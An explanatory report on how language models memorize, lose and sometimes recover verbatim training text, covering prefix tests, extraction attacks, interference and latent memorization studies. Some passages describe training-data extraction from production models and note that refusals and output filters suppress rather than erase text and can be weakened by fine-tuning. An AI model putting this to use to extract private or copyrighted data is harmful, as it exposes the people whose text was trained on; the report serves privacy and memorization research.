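# Resurfacing of forgotten pretraining text after later fine-tuning

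## What it means for a model to memorize, forget or withhold text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. In the process, it learns some passages so closely that it can output them word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorization. Many memorized passages stop appearing after further training, or after the developer turns the raw model into a chat assistant. Some of these return after still more training, even when the new training data does not contain them. This matters to people whose private details or copyrighted work went into the training data, and to developers who want to promise that a passage is gone.

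### How text gets into a model

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about 75 English words per 100 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (32,000 in Meta's Llama 1). Given any sequence, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and a separate rule, the decoding scheme, picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, favoring the more probable ones. The chosen token is added to the sequence, and the process repeats.

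The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly the network's units influence one another. Training changes these weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each next token in a vast collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Training stores a passage in the weights by repeatedly making its tokens more probable, since the network has no separate component for storing documents.

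Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, chosen datasets. Chat training combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (rewarding some outputs and penalizing others) to make a base model answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. The finished product often also has filters that check the model's inputs and outputs without changing its weights. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals throughout training. Pythia, a family of open models built for research, has frequent public checkpoints and a known order of training data, so a researcher can test a model just before it was trained on a passage, just after, and much later.

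### The prefix test

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. Memorization is a property of a model's weights, while extraction occurs when the model outputs the memorized text. Researchers can't read a passage directly from the weights, so they mostly infer memorization from extraction.

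Their usual instrument goes back to Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. Take a passage from the training data and split it into a prefix p of k tokens and a suffix s of the next l tokens. Give the model p, let it continue by greedy decoding, and compare. If the continuation equals s exactly, the passage counts as memorized. With the training text "My phone number is 555-6789" and the prefix "My phone number is", the model passes if it returns the number. An invented passage will serve for the rest of the vocabulary:

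> The ferry to Marrow Island leaves the north quay at ten past six, and the harbor master rings a brass bell twice before he lets the ropes go. In winter he rings it three times, because the fishermen sleep badly and because his wife, while she lived, always missed the second bell and had to run the length of the quay in her good shoes.

The first sentence can be the prefix. The second, which is 37 words or about 50 tokens long, is the suffix the model has to return.

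The prefix test is still the common way to measure memorization, according to *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), but its results depend on the settings. Carlini and colleagues kept the suffix at 50 tokens and varied the length of the prefix. A model with 6 billion weights completed 33 percent of their test passages from a 50-token prefix and 65 percent from a 450-token prefix. Their sample deliberately over-represented passages that occur many times in the training data, so these percentages do not apply to the training data as a whole. They concluded that some strings stay "hidden" until the prompt is long enough.

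Greedy decoding can also miss text that the model produces readily. In an example from Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, the largest Pythia model received a 50-token prefix and reproduced the next 36 tokens correctly. The correct token after that ranked second. Greedy decoding took the first-ranked one, and the text never got back on course. Under top-k sampling the same model returned the entire 50-token suffix with probability 16.2 percent. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens, each given everything before it:

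P(s | p) = P(s₁ | p) × P(s₂ | p, s₁) × … × P(sₗ | p, s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

Running the whole passage through the model once gives all the factors, without sampling thousands of outputs. If a single attempt succeeds with probability P, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. When P is 16.2 percent, ten attempts give about an 83 percent chance of at least one success.

A test that requires an exact match can also miss text the model has memorized. If the model continues the ferry passage with "the fishermen sleep late" and ends on "in her shoes", the test reports a failure because of two words. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, therefore count errors with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Counted in words, the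 flawed continuation has distance 2 (one substitution, one deletion). A position-by-position comparison would exaggerate the error, because one dropped word puts every later word in the wrong place. Duan and colleagues give the model 32 tokens and measure the distance over the next 64, so the score runs from 0 to 64 instead of being a yes or no. Other researchers divide the distance by the length of the text and count a continuation as an approximate match if the result is below a cutoff. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists this method alongside exact matching.

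The share of text counted as extractable depends on how closely the output must match the original. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. They found 1.42 percent of the passages extractable when they required an exact match and 2.57 percent when they allowed small deviations.

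### Discoverable and extractable text

Whoever runs the prefix test already has the passage. That suits a developer auditing a model, but it does not show what a stranger could get. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, gave the two situations separate names. A passage is discoverable if the model completes it from its true prefix. It is extractable if someone with no access to the training data can construct a prompt that brings it out. The ferry passage is discoverable if the first sentence elicits the second, and extractable if a person who has never read either can get them with a guess, a generic request or a scrap of unrelated text. (Carlini and colleagues had used "extractable" for what is here called discoverable, so the word needs care in older papers.)

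Early estimates of discoverable and extractable memorization were very far apart. Prefix tests with about 50 tokens of context showed that many models discoverably memorize roughly 1 percent of their training data, while the best-known outside attack, on GPT-2, had confirmed about 600 passages. Nasr and colleagues traced most of the gap to how the attack's output was checked. The GPT-2 attack had extracted far more memorized text than anyone had been able to confirm, because the attackers looked up candidate passages by hand with a search engine. Nasr's group prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and automatically searched the models' training data for matches. Depending on the model, 0.16 to 1.44 percent of the output tokens were memorized text, and the output contained about 365,000 to 2.9 million distinct memorized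 50-token strings.

### Why researchers ask for fifty tokens

A match between a model's output and its training text is evidence of memorization only if the model would not have produced the same words without having trained on that text. For example, any competent model continues "thank you very" with "much". Longer matches are less likely to be coincidences, because each additional word could have been different.

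To choose a minimum length, Nasr and colleagues compared the largest public training collection with news articles written after it was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that to 50 to be safe, and 50 tokens is now the field's standard minimum. Cooper puts this at roughly 37 words, but the conversion depends on the text. In the collection that Carlini and colleagues used, which includes a good deal of computer code, 50 tokens averaged 25 words.

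A later experiment shows that requiring longer matches reduces false positives. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. As a negative control, they used 5,000 passages from entries dated after its training had ended, which the model should not have been able to memorize. When the model had to return only 10 tokens, it did so for 7.54 percent of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84 percent measured on the control, so predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. At 50 tokens the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the single control match turned out to be text that the model had seen in training. Researchers still dispute whether many matches of as few as five words can together be evidence of memorization.

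A long match with training text does not always show memorization. A chatbot told to repeat a paragraph will repeat it whether or not it was trained on it. Lists and formulaic text are predictable over long stretches, which is why Nasr and colleagues also discard matches such as runs of numbers. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes a Pythia model that completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as in its training data, where the sequence occurs once. A checkpoint from before the model had seen the sequence produced it too, so the match did not show memorization from a single exposure. The researchers wanted to know what the model would do if it had never seen the passage, and an earlier checkpoint is one easy way to approximate the answer.

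The convention guards against false alarms but does little to prevent misses. A failed match may mean that the weights hold nothing of the passage, or only that this prompt and decoding scheme did not elicit it.

### Erased, latent and suppressed text

A passage that a model used to produce but no longer does can be in one of three states. Their definitions depend on the passage's trace, meaning whatever remains in the weights because the model trained on that passage.

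- **Erased** text has left no more trace than a model never trained on it would show.
- **Latent** text still has a trace, although ordinary prompting of the current checkpoint does not reproduce it.
- **Suppressed** text is text the model could still produce, but chat training or an output filter keeps it from appearing.

Erasure is a demanding standard because it compares the model with a hypothetical one trained without the text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for removing chosen material from a trained model, applies the same standard to what it calls true forgetting. The model must match one trained from scratch without the material, in its internal representations as well as its outputs. The survey contrasts this with behavioral suppression, in which the outputs stop but the knowledge may persist, so the term includes both latent and suppressed text as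 defined here. This report separates the two because they have different causes. Latent text fails to come out because the weights no longer favor it strongly enough under the given prompt, while suppressed text fails to come out because the model was trained to answer differently or a filter outside the model blocks it.

Suppose three models once recited the ferry passage (the numbers here are invented). The first has since trained on so much other text that it gives the second sentence a probability of 10⁻⁴⁵, the same as a model that never saw the passage, so the passage is erased. The second model gives the sentence a probability of 10⁻¹². A user would need about a trillion attempts to see it once, but the probability is still far higher than in a model that never saw the passage, and only earlier training on the passage explains the difference, so the passage is latent. The third would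 still give the sentence a probability of 0.9 as a plain text predictor, but its developer has trained it to answer as an assistant and to avoid reciting books, so the passage is suppressed. When a user types in the first sentence, all three models reply that ferry services often run less frequently in winter and that passengers should check the timetable.

Asking again does not help much. The first two models will keep producing plausible sentences about ferries. The third may refuse, but that proves little, because a chat assistant can also refuse to recite a book that it is unable to recite. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal data that resurfaces after fine-tuning, uses the word "hidden" only to describe behavior, on the grounds that low recovery by direct questions implies neither deletion nor intact storage.

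The second model's situation occurs in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*. They counted text as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than it gave any passage of a comparable novel published after its training. By that measure, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of the book, but only 12.3 percent was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, even with the true preceding text as the prompt.

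Someone who can see the model's probabilities or train it further has more evidence about whether a passage is erased, latent or suppressed than someone who can only read its replies. The passage's state affects what can bring it back. If the ferry passage is erased, the model has to learn it again from a source that contains it. If it is latent, training on something else may shift the weights enough to bring it back. If it is suppressed, an unusual prompt or a little fine-tuning may be enough.

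## How a memorized passage stops appearing

A model can stop reciting a memorized passage for two reasons. Further training may change the weights that produced it, which researchers call interference. Suppression occurs when the developer trains the model to answer differently or adds instructions and filters around it. Most commercial chatbots have gone through both, so a user who reads only the replies sees the combined result.

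### Interference

Training reduces the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. A well-memorized passage has a loss close to zero. To learn the ferry passage, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on the passage. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

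The weights that help the model predict the ferry passage also affect its predictions on other text. The next batch may contain recipes, court judgments and shipping forecasts, and training on these changes the same weights again. Suppose several of the new documents mention people who sleep late. After "the fishermen sleep", "late" then becomes slightly more probable and "badly" slightly less, even though none of these documents contain the ferry passage.

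Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, wrote this effect as an equation. Each training step subtracts an update u from the weights. If g is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the step, then

change in the passage's loss = −‖g‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(g, u)

Here ‖g‖ measures how sensitive the passage's loss is to changes in the weights, and ‖u‖ is the size of the step. The cosine runs from −1 to 1. A positive cosine means the step lowers the passage's loss, and a negative one means the step raises it. When the cosine is near zero, even a large step barely changes the loss, which is how some passages stay memorized through very long training on other text.

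Eichin and colleagues applied the equation to Pythia and compared memorized passages that occur more than five times in the training data with those that occur five times or fewer. Updates from other data worked against the often-repeated passages from about step 256 to the end of training, as did weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step. The damage was concentrated in the network's lowest layers, and each new copy of the passage repaired it. For the rare passages, the cosine stayed near zero on average. However, the rare group contains only passages that the finished model still reproduces, so it leaves out those the model learned and then lost. The researchers also simulated one update at each saved checkpoint instead of following all of training, and they had to approximate the optimizer's internal state, which Pythia's developers did not publish.

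### Measurements during pretraining

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues made an early systematic measurement in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022). They trained pairs of models, one with planted examples and one without, then continued training both on ordinary data and checked at intervals whether an attacker could still tell which model had seen the planted examples. They count an example as forgotten k steps after the model last trained on it if a given attack succeeds no more often than a chosen rate, such as the rate of random guessing.

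For planted strings they used a score called exposure. The attacker ranks all strings of the same format by the model's loss, and the score is

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

In a speech recognition model, the exposure of memorized strings fell from 14.0 to 5.6 within 10,000 steps of their last appearance in training, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was roughly 2. A language model with 110 million weights, small for its time, reached an exposure of only 2 and dropped back within 10,000 steps to 1, the level expected from guessing. Repetition greatly slowed the decline. In an image classifier, examples planted ten times were easier to detect after 20,000 steps than examples planted once were after 200.

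In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the complete training set and the exact order of the batches for a small image classifier. This attacker could rerun the training with and without an example and compare the results. After 95 passes through the data, it still identified examples from the fifth pass with 97 percent accuracy, so those examples had left a lasting difference in the weights. An attacker without the batch order could not separate that difference from the random effects of later data. The researchers therefore say that a failed attack cannot prove forgetting.

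In *Hubble*, a later study of larger models, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted book passages, biographies and test questions in the pretraining data of models with 1 billion weights, with up to 256 copies of each. When all the copies fell in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they all fell in the last quarter, the model memorized more than one trained on the same copies spread over the whole run. This fits the idea that a model must keep training on a passage to keep it memorized. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, saw the same pattern on a shorter timescale while retraining the open model OLMo 2. The likelihood the model assigned to a batch jumped just after it trained on that batch, and later training undid much of the gain.

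The evidence on order is not unanimous. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open multilingual models, found that planted passages from the first 9 trillion tokens seemed more strongly memorized than those from the last 3 trillion. This is a weak counterexample, because the developers trained the models with a method that hides some tokens to prevent verbatim memorization, and overall recall of the planted passages was no higher than for passages the models had never seen.

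Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme form of interference in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*. They made a Pythia model with 1 billion weights memorize a series of random 1,024-token strings, training it for 50 rounds on each before moving to the next. Accuracy on old strings fell as the model learned new ones, though it fell more slowly for strings late in the series. The model also learned later strings faster. It needed 29 rounds to learn the first string almost perfectly, but only 8 after it had learned fifteen others. Pretraining mixes far more varied text, so these rates do not carry over to it.

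Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested which of Pythia's first 23 million training sequences each of seven checkpoints could complete, using a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation. For the model with 12 billion weights, their published figures imply that only about 48 percent of the sequences memorized at either the first or the last checkpoint were memorized at both.

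Most of that mismatch is not forgetting. About 92 percent of the sequences memorized at the first checkpoint were still memorized at the end, but they made up only half of the final set. The other half consists of sequences that the early checkpoint had already trained on and could not yet complete. (Some passages become extractable with no further exposure at all, as the next section describes.)

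Even the 8 percent that disappeared may overstate the loss. The share was about the same starting from the first checkpoint or the fourth, though steady forgetting should have removed more of the older set. When Eichin and colleagues retested sequences from the published lists of what the finished models had memorized, 10 to 20 percent failed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Some passages are evidently so close to failing the test that they can fail it without any further training.

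### Measurements during fine-tuning

Forgetting is worse in fine-tuning because the new data is narrow and the old data is usually absent. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on subjects such as physics papers, emails and mathematics problems. The models' loss on pretraining-type text rose throughout fine-tuning, and the smallest models lost up to 80 percent of the progress they had made in pretraining.

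They also tried replay, which means mixing a little pretraining data into the fine-tuning data. Across 1,500 runs the final loss followed the formula

loss after = loss before + A × Dᵝ / ((1 + B × p) × N)ᵅ + E

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N the number of weights and p the replayed share. The remaining letters are constants fitted for each subject. More fine-tuning data raises the loss, and a larger model limits the rise. B is in the hundreds or thousands, so a small p has a large effect. With the fitted constants, a replayed share of 1 percent cuts the middle term by half for Wikipedia text, to a quarter for research papers, and to less than a thirtieth of its size only when the share is raised slightly above 1 percent for mathematics problems.

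Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with different numbers of adjustable weights. Forgetting increased with the number of adjustable weights and the number of training steps. It was also closely related to how well the model learned the new data, so stopping early or adjusting fewer weights did not reduce forgetting without also reducing learning.

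None of these losses measures recitation. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured it in a model with 7 billion weights after a further 30 billion tokens of pretraining, two-thirds Danish text and one-third the original English collection. The extra training only modestly reduced long word-for-word reproduction of the original collection. Because so much of the extra training replayed that collection, this is a mild test of interference.

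### Why recitation can end suddenly

Interference is gradual, but a passage comes out whole only if every one of its tokens does. The probability of a 50-token suffix is a product of fifty factors, so a small decline in each one becomes a large decline in the whole:

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 tokens | Average attempts per success | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 0.01 |
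| 0.95 | 0.08 | 13 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 194 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.00001 | 70,000 | 0.22 |

A user who tries ten times will almost certainly see the passage in the first row and almost certainly miss it in the third, even though the model there still gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if its probability is at least 0.001, or an average of about 0.87 per token over 50 tokens, so the passage in the third row is still extractable by their standard.

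Greedy decoding, by contrast, reproduces the passage in all four rows, because a token with a probability of 0.80 is always the most probable one. But it fails as soon as another token becomes more probable than the correct one at any position. Suppose 49 tokens of the ferry suffix each have a probability of 0.99, while the remaining token, "badly", has 0.46 and the alternative "late" has 0.45. Greedy decoding returns the whole suffix. If a small update swaps the last two probabilities, greedy decoding picks "late", and the rest of the text may change too. The probability of the true suffix has only fallen from 28.1 to 27.5 percent, so sampling would still produce it about once in four attempts.

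It is less clear how often near misses like this explain a failed test. Carlini and colleagues repeated some of their tests with beam search, which tracks many candidate continuations at once to find a more probable text overall. With 100 candidates, it recovered just under 2 percentage points more memorized text on average, and 5.6 points at most. But beam search returns only the most probable text it finds, so it will also miss a passage that ranks second.

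### Suppression

Some forms of suppression, such as chat training, change the weights, while others leave them untouched. Chat training makes an assistant's answer the more likely output when the input is formatted as a conversation. If a user types the first sentence of the ferry passage, a remark about ferries is now more probable than the second sentence. Training the model to refuse certain requests similarly makes the opening words of a refusal the most probable output. Neither kind of training necessarily lowers the passage's probability when the same sentence is given as plain text rather than in a conversation. A later section covers how much pretraining text chat models reproduce under unusual prompts.

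Refusals depend on the weights, so interference can weaken them too. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 news articles and found that the model lost some of its trained safety behavior along with some of its knowledge. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken both a memorized passage and the refusal that hides it, and whether a user sees the passage depends on which fades first.

A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, such as an instruction not to quote song lyrics at length. It does not change the model's weights. The model computes its probabilities from everything in its input, so the instruction affects them only while it is present.

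An output filter checks the finished text and changes neither the model's weights nor its probabilities. If it looks only for exact matches, it will miss a copy with a few altered words. Another kind of safeguard works during generation by blocking tokens that would complete a copied passage, and it also leaves the weights unchanged. Biderman and colleagues mention one, built by Ippolito and colleagues in 2022, that stopped all verbatim output but was easy to get around. Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs them privately gets the effects of chat training without the developer's system prompt or filter.

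A memorized passage can also fail to appear, even without interference or suppression, because nobody enters a prompt that elicits it. Barmina and colleagues tested three models that had received no chat training. A measure of near-verbatim overlap with training text was 4 to 57 times higher when the prompts were the true openings of training documents than when they were everyday sentences. With no prompt, the models reproduced about as much training text as with the true openings, or more, in three of four comparisons, but most of it was licenses, code and templates that occur many times in the data.

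### Why a higher loss does not show that a passage is gone

A rise in loss on old data does not show that the model has lost the passages in it. Take the model in which the 50-token ferry sentence is latent, with a probability of 10⁻¹². If the probability was 0.9 just after the model learned the sentence, the loss has risen more than 200-fold, from about 0.002 per token to 0.55. A model that never trained on the sentence has a loss of 2.07 per token. Comparing the two models can establish that the sentence is latent, which the size of the rise cannot.

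Comparing a model's loss on passages it was trained on with its loss on similar passages it wasn't can reveal memorization that recitation tests miss. Wei and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion weights had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages planted four times in its training data than on similar passages left out. Tests of exact recitation showed no difference until the passages had been planted 16 times.

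An average over many texts is an even weaker guide, because gains on some texts offset losses on others. After fine-tuning Llama 2 on a set of instructions, Kalajdzievski found that its accuracy on a reasoning test fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 percent, yet it gave the same answer as the original model on just 67.2 percent of the questions. Average loss can likewise rise only modestly when the model can no longer recite some passages at all but recites others as well as before.

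Bethune and colleagues report losses on held-out text of the same general kind as the pretraining data. These losses measure how well the model predicts such text, which it can do without having memorized any of it. In one of their runs with 1 percent replay, the model had seen about 600,000 replayed tokens when fine-tuning reached its best point, compared with billions of tokens in pretraining. The replayed tokens could include only a tiny fraction of the passages the model might have memorized, so the low average loss does not show that any particular passage survived.

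## Passages that return during continued training

Duan and colleagues followed passages that two open models had trained on only once. The models failed to recite some of these passages at one checkpoint but recited them at a later one, although the researchers found no further copy in the training data in between. They call this latent memorization. Interference alone would only make such passages harder to recite. The finding is the main evidence that continued pretraining can bring a passage back on its own. How far it generalizes depends on which passages they chose and how well their search for copies worked.

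### Scores that fluctuate without rising

The two models were Pythia, with 1 billion weights, and Amber-7B, with 7 billion. Both are open models with public checkpoints and a known order of training data. For Pythia, the researchers used twelve checkpoints, one every 3,000 steps from step 10,000 to 43,000. These steps cover less than a third of Pythia's training and end before its second pass through the deduplicated data.

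Private records tend to be rare and unpredictable, so Duan and colleagues looked for passages with both properties. They measured unpredictability by compressing each passage with a standard program and dividing the compressed length by the original length. A list of consecutive numbers shrinks to a small fraction of its length, while a sentence full of names and odd details hardly shrinks. They kept passages with a ratio above 0.8. To find passages that occur only once, they used deduplicated training data and treated a passage as repeated if any other training example shared a run of at least 30 tokens with it.

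Duan and colleagues then measured each passage's edit distance at every checkpoint, using the 32-token prompts and 64-token continuations described earlier. The average distance showed no trend in either model, whereas steady forgetting would have raised it from one checkpoint to the next. The spread between passages also stayed about the same. Most passages changed little between neighboring checkpoints and a few changed by dozens of tokens, moving toward the original text as often as away from it. They concluded that each passage's score fluctuates around a stable level of memorization.

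They wanted to rule out a random walk, in which each change adds to the previous ones and nothing pulls the score back. In a random walk the variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, so they computed

F = variance of the distances at the last checkpoint / (n × variance at the first checkpoint)

where n is the number of checkpoints. A random walk should give a value near 1. For both models the data differed from that prediction with p below 10⁻⁸.

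The p-value is weaker evidence against a random walk than it looks, because the formula assumes that all passages start at the same point and treats the variance at the first checkpoint as the result of a single step. Some passages actually start out well memorized and others not at all. Suppose the starting variance is 100 and a random walk adds 10 in each of the eleven later intervals. The final variance is 210, but the formula gives 1,200, so the test wrongly rejects the random walk. The constant spread is better evidence, because even a slow random walk would widen it.

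A flat average also doesn't show whether the few memorized passages were forgotten. Duan and colleagues report that the vast majority of their passages were unmemorized at both step 10,000 and step 13,000, so a decline among the memorized minority would barely change the average.

### Adding noise to the weights

If a passage's score fluctuates around a stable level, a failure to reproduce it at one checkpoint may be temporary, and a small change to the weights might be enough to recover it. Duan and colleagues tested this on Pythia. They picked passages that had a distance above 50 at step 10,000 and below 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They then made 200 copies of the step-10,000 checkpoint, adding random noise of magnitude 0.002 to every weight in each copy. Each copy continued the prompt, and they kept the continuation closest to the original text.

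The best continuations from the noisy copies were about as close to the original as those from the step-19,000 model, which had trained on 9,000 more batches. Adding noise to the step-19,000 model made little difference. The researchers inferred that further training affects an old passage much as random noise does.

Their measurements of the weights fit this idea. The distance between two checkpoints was 0.0044 after 1,000 steps and 0.012 after 9,000, close to the tripling expected from a random walk over nine times as many steps. But it is unclear why the passages' scores did not drift along with the weights. Duan and colleagues suggest that some restoring process keeps a memorized passage in place, though they say this needs further experiments to confirm. Eichin and colleagues measured a near-zero cosine for rare passages, which offers a simpler explanation because the weights could then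 move a long way without affecting those passages.

Keeping the best of 200 attempts improves any passage's score, so the experiment needed controls that received the same 200 attempts. One control group contained passages the model had trained on but never recited during the period, and another contained passages from later in the training data that it had not yet reached. Noise did not recover the passages in either group, and the two groups had similar scores.

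The researchers also tried to recover the returning passages from the unmodified model by sampling 200 continuations at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable tokens). Sampling did not reliably recover them at any temperature. This does not show that the passages were as improbable as they would be for a model that had never seen them. If each of 64 tokens has a probability of 0.9, sampling produces the whole passage about once in 850 attempts, so 200 samples will usually miss it.

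Noise in the weights may recover a passage that sampling misses because it affects the whole passage at once. Suppose the correct token ranks second at ten places in the ferry passage, with a probability of 0.4 each time. Sampling draws each token separately, so all ten come out correct only about once in 10,000 attempts. A change in the weights that slightly favors the passage can move all ten tokens into first place.

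The returning passages also had a clearly lower loss than either control group. Duan and colleagues propose using the loss as a diagnostic, since anyone with the text and the model's probabilities can compute it without making noisy copies.

The low loss suggests that the returning passages were near misses of the kind described earlier. Their high edit distances do not rule this out, because one wrong word at the start can produce a large distance. If the model begins the second ferry sentence with "Tickets" instead of "In", it may write about fares for the next 60 tokens and have an edit distance above 50, even if it would have predicted nearly every later word correctly given the true text.

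Eichin and colleagues found the same gap between token predictions and recitation in the same Pythia model. They took passages that the finished model recites and measured how often earlier checkpoints ranked the correct token first, given the true preceding text. By step 10,000 the model did so for more than 80 percent of the tokens, yet around the middle of training it could recite only about half of the passages without error. A passage can therefore remain a few wrong tokens away from being recited for a long time.

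### Passages chosen because they returned

The noise experiment includes only passages that the model recited after step 10,000. It shows that noise can recover passages that training also recovered, but not what share of the passages that fail at step 10,000 will ever return. Duan and colleagues do not state that share.

The choice of passages also makes the result look stronger. The researchers selected passages that scored very badly at one checkpoint and very well at another, so their scores were unstable by design. The control passages, which the model had seen but not memorized, never scored well. The experiment could therefore only test whether noise at step 10,000 distinguished two groups already chosen for their different later behavior. The noise did distinguish them, but a forward-looking test would be more informative. A researcher would add noise to a checkpoint, list the passages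 that appear, and only then check how many return at later checkpoints.

Bordt and Pawelczyk show that such counts depend strongly on the choice of checkpoint. They sampled 1,000 sequences that OLMo 2 completed at step 90,000 and tested the model's other checkpoints on them. The model completed the largest share at step 90,000, the checkpoint used to select the sequences. Some sequences had evidently passed the test at that checkpoint by a small margin, and a different checkpoint would have produced a different list.

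### Near-copies and stock text

A passage's return is surprising only if the model was not exposed to it again. Duan and colleagues' filter removes a passage if another training example shares 30 consecutive tokens with it. A reprint of the 50-token ferry sentence with one word changed in the middle shares only two runs of about 25 tokens, so the filter would not remove the sentence. Training on that reprint would reinforce almost all of it.

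Compression does not solve this problem, because it only detects repetition inside a passage. A legal notice that appears on thousands of websites in slightly different versions can compress as poorly as a private letter.

Duan and colleagues print two passages that were complex and occurred once, but both are kinds of text that recur with small changes. One is a bot's reply in a support chat for the Ubuntu operating system, telling a Spanish speaker that most of the channels use English. The other is a blog's disclaimer, which advises readers to verify product claims with the manufacturer. At all three checkpoints shown, the model returned the disclaimer's general advice but not the next sentence, which names the blog and says it has no conflicts of interest.

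Bordt and Pawelczyk removed every verbatim occurrence of 1,000 test sequences from a model's training data and retrained the model. It still completed 74.4 percent of them word for word, which shows that removing exact copies can leave most of the recitation in place. Their experiment replicated an earlier one by Liu and colleagues, who had found about 40 percent. The sequences were short, with 25 tokens of prompt and 25 of continuation, and many were software licenses or other boilerplate, so the figure does not carry over to unusual text.

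If the model trained on near-copies of a passage between steps 10,000 and 19,000, they could explain why the passage returned during training, but not why noise recovered it from the step-10,000 checkpoint, which predates them. Near-copies before step 10,000 could explain both results. In that case the passage would not be latent in the sense defined earlier, because the trace in the model would come from a family of similar texts and not from training on that particular passage.

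The never-seen control does not settle this. Most randomly chosen unseen passages are not stock text, so the model would not have trained on near-copies of them. A stricter control would add noise to a twin model trained on the same data without the returning passages. If noise also recovered the passages from the twin, their return would not depend on the single exposure. Duan and colleagues did not train such a twin.

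### How much a model memorizes from one exposure

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued pretraining two copies of a Pythia checkpoint on the original data, but inserted new passages into the data of only one copy. The passages came from web pages published after Pythia's data collection ended, and the researchers checked that none overlapped the training data by more than 50 characters.

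To test a single exposure, the researchers placed a passage in the first batch and then trained for 200 steps, checking every 10 steps how many consecutive tokens the model could reproduce. They made memorization easier than in real pretraining by using a learning rate about twice the original, much shorter sequences, and at most 128 sequences per batch instead of 1,024. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. Even at the peak, with 128 sequences per batch, the model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced only 12 tokens on average. When they shuffled the tokens into random order, it reproduced about 5. They concluded that a model of this size is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

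They also examined what models of this kind do recite. Among text that the 6.9-billion-weight model had memorized, 94 percent occurred at least once per 5 million training sequences, or about 20 times in the whole deduplicated collection. They sorted the remaining 6 percent by hand into four types:

| Type | Share of the rare cases | Why the model can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The wording is standard, and the prompt usually supplies the variable parts |
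| Variation | 21% | More common versions differ only in spacing, punctuation or a few words |
| Pattern | 17% | The text counts upward or repeats itself |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines familiar pieces by a rule visible in the prompt |

In these cases, the exact-match search had missed copies, or a checkpoint from before the exposure could already produce the text or something close to it. The list of medical abbreviations described earlier is of the composition type. Duan and colleagues' compression filter would remove most of the pattern type, but it cannot detect templates and variations.

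### Whether both findings can hold

Huang and colleagues measured what happens to a typical new passage, while Duan and colleagues searched a very large collection for exceptions. Both results can be right if memorization from one exposure is very rare. At a rate of one in 10,000, the 16 passages in the single-exposure test would be far too few to reveal it, but the 98 million sequences in Pythia's deduplicated data would still contain almost 10,000 cases.

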